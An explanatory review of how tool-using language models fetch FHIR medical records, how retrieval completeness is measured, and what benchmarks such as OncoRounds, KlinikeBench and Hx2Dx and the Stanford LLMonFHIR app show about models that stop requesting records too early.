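# Whether tool-using language models request all the records they need, and what missing records do to their answers

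## How a language model asks for medical records, and how completeness is measured

Large language models can answer questions about a patient's medical records once a developer connects them to the system that stores the records. The whole chart is usually too long to give the model, so the model requests particular records, a program fetches them, and the model writes its answer from what it receives. If a relevant record is not among them, the answer can be wrong even though the hospital has the right information, and it may still read as well as a correct answer.

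Researchers study this problem mostly with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or patient cases with known answers. Some benchmarks log both the records the model requested and its conclusions. With some care, researchers can then distinguish wrong answers caused by missing data from those caused by misusing data the model had.

### Function calling

By itself, a language model only produces text. Function calling (also known as tool calling) lets that text trigger an action. The model writes a request in a fixed format, and a separate program carries it out and adds the result to the text the model reads next. *How tool use works*, Anthropic's developer documentation, states, "The model never runs anything on its own." A model that can make such calls before it answers is called an agent.

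OpenAI's guide *Function calling* describes tool use in five steps, and Anthropic's version is much the same. The developer first sends the model a question and descriptions of the tools it may use. Each description has a name, an explanation of what the tool does and when to use it, and a list of the inputs it accepts. In *Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents in Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources (FHIR)*, Knorr, Müller and colleagues (2026) trained a small model to answer questions about hospital patients. Their main tool, `fhir_query`, is typical. It takes two inputs, a type of record and a patient's ID, and its description includes the advice "Use multiple calls to gather all the data you need before answering."

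The model then replies with a call instead of an answer. To fetch the prescriptions of patient 123, it would write something like this:

`{"name": "fhir_query", "arguments": {"resource_type": "MedicationRequest", "patient_fhir_id": "123"}}`

In the third step, the developer's program reads the call and runs the matching query against the record system. In the fourth, it sends the original question, the call and the output back to the model. The model has no access to the tool's code and no direct access to the database, so its information about a particular chart has to come from the tool's description and results.

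In the fifth step, which matters most for completeness, the model either writes a final answer or makes another call, which repeats the loop. Nothing in this process checks whether the model has enough data. By default, a model from OpenAI may make no calls, one call or several. A developer can force it to make at least one call or use a particular tool, but no setting makes it continue until it has everything it needs, because the software has no list of what the question requires.

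Developers often limit how many turns a model can take. Knorr and colleagues allowed their model six turns per question during training, including the final answer. *ClinEnv* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), a simulated hospital where the model plays the attending physician, allows 60 turns for each stage of a case.

### FHIR: resources, references and queries

FHIR (Fast Healthcare Interoperability Resources), published by the standards organization HL7, is the dominant standard for exchanging health records between computer systems. Release 5 is current, and release 6 is out for a vote in HL7's *R6 Ballot (2nd Full Ballot)*. Research tends to lag a little behind. For example, *FHIR-AgentBench* (Lee, Bach and colleagues, 2025) used release 4 for its 2,931 questions about real, de-identified hospital patients.

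In FHIR, a chart is a collection of small documents called resources, each with a type and an ID. An Observation is one lab value or vital sign. A Condition is a diagnosis, a Procedure is something a clinician did to the patient, and an Encounter is a visit or a hospital stay. A MedicationRequest is a prescription or drug order, while a Medication is the drug itself. FHIR has many more types. Idrissi-Yaghir, Arzideh and colleagues (2025), in *Using a Diverse Test Suite to Assess Large Language Models*, used 17 of them, including Immunization, AllergyIntolerance and CarePlan, to test whether models can recognize a resource from its structure.

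Resources contain links to other resources, called references. For instance, an Observation has a reference to the Patient it describes. The chart is therefore a network, and the facts needed to answer one clinical question tend to be spread across several resources. Knorr and colleagues give the example of a patient who starts a drug and later has raised creatinine, a waste product that builds up in the blood when the kidneys filter poorly. The prescription is a MedicationRequest and the creatinine result is an Observation. They are connected through their references to the same Patient and Encounter.

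Drug records are particularly awkward because a MedicationRequest can either contain the drug's details or only refer to a Medication resource that has them. One chart can include both arrangements. In a patient record that Knorr and colleagues diagram, two of the three prescriptions point to a separate Medication and the third does not.

To get resources out, a program sends the server a search query. This one selects the creatinine results of patient 123 since the start of 2026:

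`Observation?patient=123&code=2160-0&date=ge2026-01-01`

The part before the question mark is the resource type. The filters after it specify the patient, the test and the date. The number 2160-0 is the code for blood creatinine in LOINC, an international catalogue of lab tests and measurements. "ge" means "greater than or equal to". The server returns the Observations that pass all three filters.

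Some of the search rules make it easy to lose records without noticing. If a query contains a code that the server does not know, the server should return an empty list, not an error. HL7 states that "An empty search result is not a failure." Long lists may come in pages, and the program has to fetch each page separately. A query can also use the `_include` parameter to request resources that the results refer to, but the server leaves out any it cannot find and does not report the omission. Servers should normally ignore filters they do not recognize, so a query with an unrecognized filter usually returns more data than intended.

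Models know most of these rules. Idrissi-Yaghir and colleagues tested a range of models on 150 multiple-choice questions about FHIR's web interface, and GPT-4o answered 93% correctly and DeepSeek-V3 94%. GPT-4o had also written the questions, which experts then checked, so its own score may be inflated. Since both models date from 2024, ignorance of the standard probably explains little of what today's models miss. But a model cannot learn from the standard how a particular hospital applies it, such as which code it uses for respiratory rate or where it puts the name of a drug.

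### How a record goes missing

A retrieval gap is an existing record that the answer requires but the model doesn't have when it answers. The simplest cause is under-requesting, where the model never asks for the record. For example, a model under-requests if it fetches a patient's prescriptions and declares them safe for the kidneys without looking up any kidney tests. In other cases, the model looks for the record but doesn't receive it.

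A model may look under the wrong resource type. Lee and colleagues describe an agent that had to count how many times a patient had ostomy output (waste that leaves the body through a surgical opening in the abdomen) after a certain date. The agent fetched 98 Procedures, found no match and answered 0. The output was recorded under Observations, and the correct count was 68.

A query can also be too narrow. Another agent in the same benchmark had to find the first time that day when a patient's respiratory rate was below 23 breaths a minute. It reasonably searched under the LOINC code for respiratory rate, but the data used a local code. The server returned an empty list, and the agent reported that no such observation existed, although the data included a reading of 21 at 2 a.m.

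An agent can also miss information by not following references between records. A third agent had to count a patient's prescriptions for famotidine, a drug that reduces stomach acid, during their last hospital stay. It fetched 77 MedicationRequests and searched for the drug's name in a field that none of them used. The names were in the Medication resources that the prescriptions pointed to. The agent answered 0, but the correct answer was 1. Lee and colleagues class this as an error of interpretation, since the agent had the right prescriptions but misunderstood their structure. By the definition above it is also a retrieval gap, because the resources with the names never reached the model. The same mistake can therefore count as a failure of either retrieval or reasoning.

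Sometimes the test set-up prevents the agent from following a link between records. In one version of their test, Lee and colleagues limited the agent to a single retrieval call. When asked whether a patient had a certain ultrasound procedure during their first hospital visit, the agent found the visit but could not then fetch the procedures. It never requested them, but it seems unfair to hold that against the model.

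Finally, a record can drop out between the server and the model. HL7 calls it "probably unsafe" to search only for a patient's allergies with the status "active", because the search leaves out every allergy for which nobody entered a status. Text can also exceed the model's context window, the amount it can read at once. The average full chart in FHIR-AgentBench is about 3 million tokens (word fragments). In the system that Knorr and colleagues built, records go into a workspace and the model reads only what its own code prints, so it may never read some of the records there.

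Data that nobody recorded do not count as a retrieval gap. If a patient never had a kidney test, the model cannot find a result by searching. Lee and colleagues found that about 24% of their questions had an empty answer, and they deliberately kept those questions. Their data also contain no costs at all, so nobody could use them to work out what a patient's procedures cost.

A model gets the same empty list whether the test never took place or the hospital filed it under a code the query did not include. HL7 allows servers to attach a warning to an empty result, for instance that there is no such patient, but does not require them to. The model has to try another query to find out which situation it is in, whereas the builders of a benchmark can check the answer key.

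### Recall and precision

To score retrieval, someone first has to settle which records a question needs. Lee and colleagues already had a database query that computed the correct answer to each question. They altered each query to return every row behind the answer, and then matched those rows to FHIR resources. Call the resulting set of needed records N, and the set of records the agent retrieved R. With vertical bars for "the number of records in" and ∩ for "the records that are in both", the two standard measures are:

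recall = |R ∩ N| / |N|

precision = |R ∩ N| / |R|

Recall is the share of the needed records that the agent retrieved, so a retrieval gap lowers it. Precision is the share of the retrieved records that the agent needed, which falls when it retrieves irrelevant material.

If a question needs no records or the agent retrieves none, one of the formulas would divide by zero, so the benchmark has rules for those cases. If the question needs no records and the agent retrieves some, precision is 0 and the question is left out of the recall average. If the question needs records and the agent retrieves none, recall is 0 and the question is left out of the precision average. If no records are needed and none are retrieved, the agent scores 1 on both. This last rule is reasonable, but it gives an agent that never retrieves anything full marks for retrieval on roughly a quarter of the questions.

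Suppose a doctor asks whether a patient's three medicines are safe for the patient's kidneys. Answering requires nine records: three MedicationRequests for the doses, three Medications for the drug names, two Observations (the two latest creatinine results, to see whether the level is rising) and one Condition (a diagnosis of chronic kidney disease).

A model that fetches only the MedicationRequests has a recall of 3/9, or 33%, and a precision of 1. Despite the perfect precision, it cannot answer the question, because these records contain some doses but neither the names of the drugs nor any information about the kidneys. If the model also fetches all 400 of the patient's Observations, it has 403 records, of which it needs five. Recall rises to 5/9 and precision falls to 5/403, or about 1%, but the model still cannot answer because the drug names are missing. Recall counts every needed record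 equally, even though a single missing one can make the rest useless.

### Utilization and coverage

Measuring recall requires a list of the needed records. Such a list is feasible when the question is how many times a doctor prescribed famotidine, but much harder to make when the task is to diagnose and treat someone, because competent doctors will differ over which tests they want to see first. Two benchmarks with this more open-ended kind of task use measures that don't need a list.

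Braitsch, Schmalbrock and colleagues (2026), in *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning*, gave models 20 invented blood-cancer cases, each in three rounds. In every turn the model could request one item of information or commit to a diagnosis and treatment plan. Their measure is utilization:

utilization = items the model requested / items available in that round

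They also report "request precision", the share of a model's requests that matched an available item. This is not precision in the sense above, since a request for a useless but available scan counts as a success.

Lu and colleagues measure coverage. Their simulated hospital has up to four sources of information at each stage: the patient, a nurse, a laboratory and the patient's history. Each is a language model with access to one part of a real chart. Another model acts as judge. It lists the key facts in each source's part of the chart and marks the ones that came out in that source's replies. Coverage is then an average over the sources:

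coverage of one source = key facts that came out / key facts the source holds

coverage = the sum of these shares / the number of sources

This average gives a small source as much weight as a large one. If a model obtains 9 of a nurse's 10 facts and 10 of a laboratory's 40, its coverage is the average of 0.90 and 0.25, or about 0.58, although it has only 19 of the 50 facts. Lu and colleagues also calculate an efficiency score, which divides coverage by the average number of queries per source when that number is above one. A model with a coverage of 0.5 after eight queries to four sources has an efficiency of 0.25.

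Utilization and coverage measure breadth. Their denominators consist of what the chart contains, or what a judge considers important in it, and not of what the decision at hand requires. The kidney question shows how far apart breadth and need can be. Assume that the patient's chart holds the three MedicationRequests, the three Medications, the 400 Observations and ten Conditions, 416 records in all, and count each record as one item:

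| What the model fetches | Recall | Precision | Utilization |
|---|---|---|---|
| The MedicationRequests only | 3/9 (33%) | 3/3 (100%) | 3/416 (1%) |
| The MedicationRequests and all Observations | 5/9 (56%) | 5/403 (1%) | 403/416 (97%) |
| Exactly the nine needed records | 9/9 (100%) | 9/9 (100%) | 9/416 (2%) |
| The whole chart | 9/9 (100%) | 9/416 (2%) | 416/416 (100%) |

The model that does the job perfectly has 2% utilization, while a model that cannot name any drug has 97%, so low utilization does not prove a retrieval gap. It is better evidence when a case contains little irrelevant information. That may well be true of the cases Braitsch and colleagues wrote by hand, but it is much less likely for a real chart with thousands of entries.

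None of the four measures shows whether the final answer was right. Benchmarks score that separately, and question-answering tests usually use answer correctness, the share of final answers that match the reference answer. Researchers disagree about how retrieval and correctness relate. Braitsch and colleagues argue that models stop asking too soon and commit to a diagnosis while important data are still available on request. The results of Lee and colleagues point more towards the interface, because the tools, the number of calls and the layout of the records strongly affect what a model retrieves. Lu and colleagues think that clinical reasoning is the limit, so seeing more of the chart would not necessarily improve a model's decisions.

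## The Stanford health-record app whose model left records unrequested

Doctors at Stanford were rating an iPhone app that lets patients ask questions about their own health records when some of them noticed that its model had not requested every record it needed. Their small test is older than any of these benchmarks. *LLM on FHIR* (Schmiedmayer, Rao and colleagues), a January 2024 preprint, described the app and the test. *LLMonFHIR* (Schmiedmayer, Rao and colleagues, 2025) reported a slightly larger version of the test in *JACC: Advances*. Both versions used GPT-4 Turbo (`gpt-4-1106-preview`), which OpenAI released in November 2023.

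The team built the app to help people who have access to their health records but struggle to understand them, not to study retrieval. It explains records in simple language, reads answers aloud and works in several languages. As far as they knew, it was the first patient-facing app to use a language model on records from FHIR interfaces. Their evidence about missing records is limited, but it shows how hard it is to say why a record is missing, since the app could serve as an example for each of the three views.

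### How records reached the model

The app takes a patient's records from Apple Health, which collects them from different hospitals. Schmiedmayer and colleagues mention charts with over 10,000 resources and 800,000 lines of FHIR data, of which a typical context window holds only a fraction. They also wanted to keep the input short because models tend to miss material in the middle of a long input, and long inputs are slow and expensive to process.

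The app therefore filtered the chart before the model could choose anything. It kept only active outpatient medications. For conditions, lab values and other observations, it kept the most recent one of each type. *SUPaHOT*, a Stanford student project by Brockman, Boord and Hemkat, reports that 100 to 300 records usually remained after filtering. The project rebuilt the process with smaller models, and the app's developers mentored the students.

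This made some questions impossible to answer. In the kidney example above, the model needs the two latest creatinine results to see whether the level is rising. The app would have discarded the older one, so the model could not have retrieved it with any request.

The model then chose from a list of the remaining records. Each entry gave the resource type, a name and a date. For a prescription, the name and date would be the drug and the day the patient started it. The list was part of the description of a tool called `get_resources`, which the model could use at any point in the conversation to request a single record or a whole type. This is easier than writing FHIR queries, because the list shows which records exist and the model doesn't have to guess how the hospital coded them. However, the entries didn't include results. An entry showed that there was a creatinine test from a certain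 day but not whether the level was high, so the model couldn't pick out the abnormal results without requesting the normal ones as well.

Even when the model requested a record, it received only a summary of fewer than 100 words, which the app had a language model write.

In the system prompt (the standing instructions to the model), the developers tell the model to obtain the records it needs to answer properly, with allergies as an example, and recommend requesting every MedicationRequest for questions about medication. But they also tell it to focus on recent records, and add, "Try to reduce the number of requested resources to a reasonable scope." They do not define a reasonable scope.

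### What the doctors found

The team tested the app on six patients from SyntheticMass, a collection of a million computer-generated patient records. The patients were aged 8 to 82, and the team chose them to represent different heart conditions and procedures. For each patient, a doctor started a new conversation and asked seven questions in a fixed order. The first three were about the patient's current medications, their side effects and allergies to them. The doctor then asked for a summary of the patient's conditions, advice on healthy habits and the same summary in German. The last question asked for the patient's latest lab results, an explanation of them and advice on improving them.

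In the preprint, four doctors each reviewed all six patients, for a total of 168 answers (6 × 7 × 4). The journal version has five doctors and 210 answers. The doctors scored every answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, understandability and relevance, checking the patients' records to judge accuracy. The relevance score came closest to measuring completeness, because the journal version defines a relevant answer as one with all the essential components. But vague or tangential material also lowered this score, so the reason for a low score is unclear.

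Across all 210 answers, the median was 5 out of 5 on each of the three scales. The medians for the individual questions were nearly as high:

| Question | Accuracy | Understandability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current medications | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Side effects | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Allergies to medications | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Summary of conditions | 4.5 | 5 | 4.5 |
| Healthy habits | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Summary in German | 5 | 5 | 5 |
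| Laboratory values | 4 | 5 | 4 |

Each number in the table is the median of 30 scores, so a median of 5 could include 14 lower scores. The high scores on allergies are also weaker evidence than they seem that the model retrieved the records. Schmiedmayer and colleagues report that the model consistently recognized when a patient had no allergies, but four of the six patients had none, so a model that never checked could have given those patients the same correct answer.

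The summaries of conditions were less reliable. No two were identical, even for the same patient, and about 20% left out conditions. If that estimate covers all 30 summaries in the journal version, about six were incomplete. The omissions followed no consistent pattern.

The model handled the laboratory question worst. Scores covered the full range on all three scales (the journal version gives the range as 0 to 5, although the five-point scale starts at 1). Schmiedmayer and colleagues attribute this mostly to the model's difficulty retrieving lab results through function calls. Several answers lacked the data to be useful. The preprint reproduces one in which the model requested no records and gave no relevant answer. In one case, possibly the same one, the model avoided the question and referred the patient to their healthcare provider.

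According to the preprint, doctors who deducted points said that answers sometimes lacked information from the chart, and they "observed that the model did not request all necessary resources". Schmiedmayer and colleagues do not say how many doctors noticed this or in how many answers. In the journal version, they write that the model's requests varied significantly when doctors asked identical questions, and that this left out relevant data.

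### Three readings of the same results

The laboratory answer for which the model made no requests best supports the view that models stop requesting records too soon. The tool's description listed the available records, so the model should have been able to identify lab results to request. The variation between runs also supports this view, because if the model requests a record in one conversation but not in another about the same patient, the record was available and the model was able to request it. When the model did retrieve the lab values, the doctors mostly thought its summaries were accurate, so missing data probably harmed the answers to this question more than poor interpretation did.

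The Stanford test shows that the model requested too few records, but not how often this happened. Nobody listed the records that each question needed, and neither version of the paper says how many records the model requested, so recall cannot be calculated. Later benchmarks count requests.

The prompt gives some reason to blame the interface for the missing records. The developers told the model to keep its requests down, so a model that requested too little was partly following instructions. The model also did well on the questions about allergies and medications, for which the prompt contains specific retrieval advice, and worse on the laboratory question, for which it contains none. This comparison is only suggestive, because the laboratory question was probably harder anyway. It may call for many more records, and it always came last, when the conversation was longest.

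Some lab results may also never have made it onto the list. Ecosyste.ms' *Recent Releases of llmonfhir*, a collection of the project's release notes, includes a "Resources Cutoff" and "Resource Limits" in the early version that introduced function calling. The notes include no explanation of how either worked, but a cutoff on a long list could remove records that a chart has in large numbers, such as lab results.

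The filter is a poor explanation for the missing conditions, though. It follows fixed rules, so it should remove the same records every time, but the omissions changed from one run to the next. It also keeps the latest record of every type of condition, so it should normally keep a current diagnosis. The cause must be something that varied between conversations, which could be the model's requests, the short summaries or the final answer.

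Reasoning may therefore be the bigger problem. The model may have requested a condition, received its summary and then left it out, especially since the prompt asked for short responses. The doctors also found mistakes that had nothing to do with missing records. The model said a patient was taking insulin for prediabetes when the chart had a diagnosis of type 2 diabetes. It listed education and refugee status among medical conditions, described old conditions as recent, and called lab values too high when they were barely outside the normal range. Some answers about medication lacked the dose or how to take the drug. The model may well have requested the right prescription and received a 100-word summary that omitted these details, which would again be a fault in the interface.

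The laboratory results suggest that the model was missing data rather than misreading it, but the incomplete summaries of conditions could have either cause. The default prompt included a line about reducing requests throughout the test, so the test can't separate the model's own tendency to stop early from the effect of that line. Separating them would require repeating the same questions without the line and recording what the model requested.

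Brockman and colleagues changed how the model selected records. They gave their models a question and the label of one record (for example, "Condition Cardiac Arrest 06-19-2018") and asked whether the record might be relevant, rather than having the models choose from a list. They repeated this for 20 records per question and compared the choices with those of GPT-3.5 Turbo. Before training on the task, a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters had a recall of 95% and a precision of 22%. After training, its recall fell to 44% and its precision rose to 55%.

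Llama 2 came close to selecting every record, which makes the first result less impressive. GPT-3.5 selected roughly a quarter of the records, so selecting all of them would give perfect recall and a precision of around 25%. The scores also measure agreement with GPT-3.5, whose own selections may have been poor. But they show how much the selection can change with the set-up. Brockman and colleagues trained the model on three irrelevant records for every relevant one, and they think this made it too selective.

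They also considered precision slightly more important than recall at this stage, because a patient can ask a follow-up question more easily than sort relevant information from irrelevant. This reasoning holds when missing records leave an obvious gap, as when someone asks for lab values and gets none. It is much weaker when a summary of conditions omits one, because a patient who doesn't know about the omission has no reason to ask again.

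### Later versions and newer models

In the journal version, Schmiedmayer and colleagues planned to let the model include dates in its requests, so that it could reach the history that the filter removed. The notes to release 0.4.0, StanfordBDHG's *Stanford LLMonFHIR* (2025), list an improvement to how the app selects records, without details, and the addition of clinical notes and discharge reports. The release also lets users adjust the model's temperature, which controls how random its output is. The preprint had suggested lowering it to make answers more consistent. A lower temperature might make the model request the same records each time, but it could still request too few.

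The app has also moved to newer models. Release 0.6.0, StanfordBDHG's *Stanford LLMonFHIR* (2026), fixes an error with GPT-5. The project's code repository, StanfordBDHG's *LLMonFHIR*, now includes a tool that simulates conversations. A researcher picks a patient, a list of questions, a model and a temperature, and the tool runs the conversation as many times as they like and saves a report of each run. The example in the instructions uses GPT-4o and a patient who asks about her fertility and hormone levels. The researcher can also replace the system prompt, so they could use the tool to run the missing experiment on the line about reducing requests. The repository's instructions and the release notes give no results, and the doctors' published ratings apply to a model from 2023.

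*Serialisation Strategy Matters* (2026), which names the Stanford app as its most direct predecessor, tests how the format of prescriptions affects a model's performance. The prescriptions are already chosen for the task, so the paper doesn't examine how a model selects records.

*Evaluating the Utility of Personal Health Records in Personalized Health AI* (2026) cites surveys in which about a third of US adults had asked a language model health questions in the past year, and 41% of those had uploaded personal medical information. Several commercial chatbots now let users connect their health records, but the same paper notes that nobody has thoroughly studied how good the answers are when the records are complex.

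## The view that models stop asking too soon

On this view, language models have enough medical knowledge to use the missing records but answer before requesting them. Braitsch and colleagues make the most detailed case for it with OncoRounds, their benchmark of 20 invented blood-cancer cases. They conclude that current models fall short in this field because they fail to look for information, not because they lack medical knowledge.

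### How OncoRounds works

A hematologist with ten years' experience wrote the cases from scratch, so that no model could have seen them in training, and seven other specialists commented on them. The cases are deliberately hard, with patients whose cancer came back or resisted treatment, or who have complications after a transplant.

In the first round, the patient has just arrived. The model sees their age, sex, main complaint and vital signs, and can request blood counts, simple imaging and similar tests. In the second round, the patient is on a hospital ward, and biopsies and more specialized scans become available. The third round adds the full pathology report, tests for chromosome changes and mutations in the cancer cells, and the detailed treatment history. Braitsch and colleagues held back the treatment history until then because it would have revealed the disease.

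The model makes requests in its own words, and GPT-5 Mini matches each one to an item in the case. Once the model decides to answer, it gives a diagnosis, alternative diagnoses and a treatment plan. Five copies of GPT-5 Mini then mark each answer as correct, partially correct (half a point) or incorrect, and the majority mark is used. Overall accuracy is the average of the scores for diagnosis, alternatives and treatment. The marks agreed well with those of the hematologist who wrote the cases.

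Limiting the model to one item per turn forces it to choose the information it needs most at each step. A single FHIR query, by contrast, can return hundreds of records, most of which the model didn't specifically choose.

### Fewer requests in every round

Braitsch and colleagues tested 32 models, the newest from February 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 had the best overall accuracy, 68.1%, and Llama 3.3 70B the worst, 40.2%. The models requested less in each round:

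| | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Requests per case | 7.5 | 4.2 | 1.8 |
| Utilization | 57% | 57% | 26% |
| Diagnosis correct | 49% | 45% | 42% |
| Diagnosis partially correct | 34% | 49% | 47% |
| Diagnosis incorrect | 17% | 7% | 12% |

The drop in requests between the first two rounds is probably harmless. Utilization stayed at 57%, so there were presumably fewer items to request. But in the third round, utilization fell by more than half. Several models made only one or two requests before committing, and a few runs included none.

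Models that obtained more of the available information tended to score higher. Across the 32 models, the correlation between utilization and overall accuracy was 0.69, so utilization statistically accounts for a little under half of the variation in scores. It predicted accuracy better than a model's release date (0.51) or size (0.45). In the third round, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the highest average score, 63%, and made 3.1 requests per case, more than almost any other model. Qwen3 Next 80B had the lowest score, 26%, and made 1.1 requests per case.

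Early mistakes also tended to last. The model's first diagnosis was wrong or only partially correct in 323 runs, and in 212 of them (65.6%) the final diagnosis was still not fully correct. The best models did much better. Claude Opus 4.5 corrected all six of its imperfect first diagnoses and Claude Opus 4.6 corrected seven of eight, while Qwen3 Next 80B corrected one of 14.

### What the models left unexamined

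In the third round, models often committed to an answer without looking at the mutation tests, the chromosome analysis or the data on the patient's response to earlier treatment. Doctors use these results to choose a treatment. Two patients with acute myeloid leukemia can need different drugs because their cancer cells have different mutations, and a doctor would not normally repeat a drug that has already failed.

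In one case, a 32-year-old woman had an aggressive lymphoma with rearrangements in two genes, MYC and BCL2, which calls for more intensive chemotherapy than the standard combination. GPT-OSS 20B wrote in its reasoning that it needed to request the test for these rearrangements and that a positive result would change the treatment. But it never requested the test. It reasoned that, without the result, "we can assume it's classic DLBCL not double hit", meaning the ordinary form of the disease, and recommended the standard chemotherapy.

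In another case, Kimi K2 Thinking settled on a diagnosis in its first turn. It concluded that a 78-year-old man had septic shock from pneumonia and proposed a sensible treatment for that, but the man also had acute leukemia, which a blood count would have revealed. Similarly, the model in the Stanford app answered a question about lab results without requesting any.

### Why models might stop early

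Braitsch and colleagues compare these failures to known errors of inexperienced doctors. Search satisficing means ending the search after finding one plausible explanation, as when a doctor finds one fracture on an X-ray and overlooks a second. Premature closure means accepting a diagnosis before checking it adequately. The two overlap, but a doctor can satisfice with a diagnosis that is correct but incomplete, whereas premature closure concerns whether the doctor has verified the diagnosis. Anchoring, a related error, means sticking to a first impression despite evidence against it.

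People who hold this view suggest that training contributes to the problem. Medical texts and exam questions mostly present complete cases, in which someone has already taken the history and chosen the relevant tests. A model trained on them gets plenty of practice interpreting findings but little deciding which ones to obtain. They also point to evidence that models do worse in long conversations and overlook material in the middle of long inputs. A case can exceed 10,000 tokens by the third round.

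These explanations are plausible, but OncoRounds doesn't test any of them. Testing them would require training otherwise identical models on complete and incomplete cases, or presenting the third round with and without the earlier conversation. The explanation based on length seems the weakest, since 10,000 tokens is a small part of what current models can read.

Separate evidence suggests that models are too willing to commit to an answer. Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, removed the correct option from 500 multiple-choice medical questions. Five leading models still picked one of the remaining options 55% to 81% of the time. This shows that models will answer when no option is right, which is not quite the same as failing to request available records. The models had nothing to request in this test, and an exam question puts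 some pressure on them to choose.

### Weaknesses in the evidence

The correlation of 0.69 is across different models, so it can't show that a given model would have done better by requesting more. Stronger models may be better at both gathering information and using it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Llama 3.3 70B made almost the same number of requests per round, 4.3 and 4.1, but their overall accuracies were 65% and 40%. Some requests fail, so equal numbers of requests don't guarantee equal utilization, but an accuracy gap this large probably has other causes as well.

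GPT-5 Mini averaged one request in the third round but still had the highest treatment score of all 32 models, 70.7% over the three rounds. This is weak evidence against the importance of the third-round data because GPT-5 Mini was also the judge. Braitsch and colleagues acknowledge that using one model family for the marking could bias the scores.

A model did not need every available item, although these cases probably contain less clutter than the real charts in ClinEnv, where requesting more items may be less closely tied to accuracy. Utilization of 26% in the third round could reflect a serious omission, a sensible choice of the one test that mattered, or something in between. No doctors worked through the cases, so an experienced hematologist's utilization is unknown.

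The figures on lasting mistakes are hard to interpret because the required answer became more specific over time. In one case, "myelodysplastic syndrome", a bone marrow disorder, was correct in the first round. By the third, a fully correct answer had to identify a relapsed or treatment-resistant leukemia of a particular subtype, with complex chromosome changes and a high-risk classification. Of the 29 models that were right at first, 26 had lost marks by the end, mostly for an incomplete or outdated version of the right diagnosis. Across all cases, about half of the correct first diagnoses (156 of 307) were no longer fully correct in the third round. Braitsch and colleagues write that wrong diagnoses persisted at nearly twice the rate of correct ones, but by their own counts, 66% of wrong diagnoses and 49% of correct ones persisted.

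The set-up may also have discouraged requests. Only 59% of requests produced new information, while 17% were invalid, 15% were for something not yet available, and 9% led to a hint about a similar item. The benchmark cancelled a run after too many wrong requests. Few runs ended this way (the models completed 1,896 of 1,920 rounds), so the cancellations can't have changed the averages much. But a model may stop making requests after several have been rejected.

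The psychological labels are based on few examples. Claude Opus 4.6 read the reasoning behind 1,008 answers from the 17 models that showed it in full, and found 93 errors of the listed kinds in 89 answers. One author checked a random sample of 50 answers. Search satisficing, premature closure and anchoring were the most common labels, but more than 90% of the answers received no label, so the labels can't account for a drop in utilization that affected models generally. The labels were this rare partly because the list of errors deliberately left out incomplete workups, which the benchmark measured separately.

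Even some of the published examples are ambiguous. MiniMax M2.5 correctly found that an 81-year-old man's myeloma had returned but missed a second bone marrow disease. Claude Opus 4.6 labeled the miss as search satisficing, but wrote in the same assessment that MiniMax M2.5 had been unable to access the bone marrow results, the genetic tests or the treatment history. If so, MiniMax M2.5 didn't stop searching simply because it had found one diagnosis.

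The paper is also inconsistent about how reasoning relates to accuracy. Claude Opus 4.6 scored the reasoning from 0 to 10 with a rubric for doctors' notes, and 91% of answers reached the threshold for high quality. According to the abstract, these scores "decorrelated from accuracy", but the correlation in the results section is a moderate 0.56 across the 17 models, not much below the 0.69 for utilization. A more defensible conclusion is that good reasoning went with better results but didn't guarantee them. A model can reason well from the data it has and still be wrong because it lacks a test result.

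### Stopping early or asking the wrong questions

A more direct test is to show a model what it would have seen if it had continued. *Can LLMs Value the Right Evidence?* (2026) does this with cases that have ten candidate diagnoses and a marked point at which the evidence is sufficient to identify the right one. When models that had committed to a wrong diagnosis before that point were given the evidence up to it, they ranked the correct diagnosis first in 49% to 78% of cases. Continuing would therefore have corrected many of the errors, but in the other 22% to 51% of cases the models still favored a wrong diagnosis.

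Clinicians can also specify in advance what a proper assessment includes, which avoids the main problem with utilization. *KlinikeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) did this for 333 simulated consultations, with a median of five required tool calls and four topics the model had to ask about. Claude Opus 5 gave the right diagnosis in 90.7% of cases but made all the required calls in only 44.1%. For GPT-5.3-codex, the figures were 84.4% and 8.7%.

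The 44.1% figure makes the omissions look larger than they are, because missing one call counts the same as missing all five. A model that made each of five calls 85% of the time, independently of the others, would make all five in about 44% of cases. Some of the required calls are actions, such as referrals, that retrieve no records. Even so, the results show that current models often skip steps that clinicians consider necessary, and that a model can do so and still reach the right diagnosis. A benchmark that scores only the diagnosis would therefore not detect the skipped steps.

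The step limit doesn't seem to be the main reason models stop too soon. Fang and colleagues raised the limit from 32 steps to 45 and 60, and then removed it, for three models on 50 of the cases. Claude Opus 5 met every requirement in 34% of cases with 32 steps, 36% with 45, 40% with 60 and 38% with no limit. GPT-6 Astra improved somewhat more, from 28% with 32 steps to 36% with no limit.

The largest of these studies suggests that the choice of questions matters more than their number. *Hx2Dx* (Ravenda, Cesarini and colleagues, 2026) turned 1,000 case reports from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. The model starts with one sentence about the patient and has up to 50 turns to question the patient and request examinations or tests. In a second version of each case, the model receives all the information at once. Ravenda and colleagues also had every model make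 a diagnosis from the consultations conducted by GLM 5.3 Flash, which was the best at gathering information for itself.

The table gives the share of diagnoses that were correct or partially correct:

| Model | Full case provided | Model asks for itself | GLM's consultation provided |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM 5.3 Flash | 79.7% | 54.4% | – |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 75.1% | 50.3% | 54.1% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 83.9% | 47.4% | 56.3% |
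| Gemini 3.5 Flash Lite | 74.7% | 38.5% | 52.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 55.1% | 25.7% | 44.9% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9% | 23.6% | 48.0% |
| Ministral 8B | 56.1% | 21.9% | 45.9% |

Every model's accuracy fell by 25 to 37 percentage points when it had to gather the information itself. Llama 4 Scout doubled its accuracy when it worked from GLM's consultations, so it could interpret much more information than it had found on its own. GPT-6 Luna ranked first with the full case but third when it had to ask for information. These results strongly support the idea that gathering information is a separate weakness from interpreting it.

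However, the full-case version also makes the task easier because it includes only the tests that the patient's real doctors thought worth doing, and some of those practically reveal the diagnosis. Anyone who had to work up the case from the beginning would therefore show part of the same loss, and the study has no doctors for comparison.

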